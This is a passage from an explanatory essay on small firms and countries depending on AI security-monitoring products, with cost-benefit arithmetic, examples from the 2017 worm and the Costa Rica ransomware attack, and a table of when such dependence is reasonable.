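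Tuncdogan's proposed platform for switching between models is meant for Britain, which has more specialists. It would send less sensitive work to the best commercial model, and secret work to an open-source or British model on local machines. It would keep its own records of what each model did and could split work so that no single company saw everything. Where possible, organisations would also use British tools alongside commercial ones and report which flaws each missed.

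This would preserve Britain's ability to replace a model, and the comparisons would help Britain audit one. The Pentagon reached a similar arrangement only after it had to remove Claude. But the platform would need skilled people to run it and to judge when one model had become worse than another. Commercial models would probably still do best at some tasks, as Tuncdogan accepts, so losing one would still be a setback. A managed provider could offer small firms a modest version of the platform, but those firms would then depend on the provider instead of the model's developer.

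Countries with few specialists may hope to skip this stage, as Ram Mohan suggested on the developing-economies panel. Some countries did this with telephones, going straight to mobiles without building many landlines. Phone users never needed to understand the network, but they could tell when a call failed, and the phone companies still employed engineers. A country might similarly do without an analyst in every firm, as long as it had some people who could tell whether the AI was working.

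A hypothetical country has 40 security analysts and 20,000 businesses. It can't give each business an analyst, but ten analysts could test the five products that most businesses use. If each staged attack takes one analyst half a day, the team could run 300 attacks on one product in 15 working days and test all five products in about fifteen weeks. A product that detected all 300 would probably miss fewer than 1% of attacks of those kinds. This testing would help small firms more than having the ten analysts each work for a different company.

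Some help also crosses borders without any agreement. In 2017 a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. Even countries with no specialists benefited, though they could not have counted on such help. In 2022, by contrast, ransomware shut down Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. After the attack, the US promised $25 million, partly for a central security operations centre, which gave Costa Rica a way to build its own skills.

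### When accepting dependence is reasonable

Suppose that, without monitoring, the thirty-person firm would lose £40,000 once every ten years, or an average of £4,000 a year. A product that costs £1,800 a year pays for itself if it prevents at least 45% of those losses. If AI doubles the number of successful attacks, the average loss rises to £8,000 a year and the product needs to prevent only 22.5% of it. An advantage for attackers can therefore strengthen the case for buying, unless it also makes the product much worse at catching attacks. The firm's inability to audit the product also matters a little less, since even a poor product can prevent enough losses to cover its price.

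Losing the vendor costs this firm little. If the product had been preventing half of the £8,000, two weeks without it would add about £150 to the firm's expected losses. A firm that had refused the product would bear the same extra loss every fortnight. A company with a security team can lose more, because its analysts' skills may have faded while the product worked. If so, when the AI stops, the company is worse off than if it had never bought the product.

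| | Buyer has staff | Buyer has no staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI favours defence | Reasonable for routine triage, if analysts recheck samples and keep some practice | Reasonable even without an audit, because the usual alternative is an unread log |
| AI favours offence | Reasonable only with a fallback that the team has tested, since the vendor could fail while attacks are frequent | Reasonable after the basics, with small automatic responses at night; a managed provider may be better if the firm can afford one |

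The evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI favours attackers, at least for now. Tuncdogan expects the danger to be greatest during the transition, before defenders adopt the same tools. After that, human skill would still matter for tasks AI could not do, giving organisations with security staff an advantage that others could not buy in a product. The gap between organisations with and without staff might then widen, even as the balance improved for defenders overall.

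A firm without security staff should be most reluctant to accept dependence when the AI would replace something better. If it drops a managed provider with good analysts to save money, it loses people who could have noticed the AI's mistakes. If it spends its only £1,800 on the product and leaves old accounts open, it pays to detect intruders while leaving them an easy way in. For the clerk's employer, a second check at sign-in would probably have stopped the thief at 3:12, whether or not a person or an AI was monitoring.
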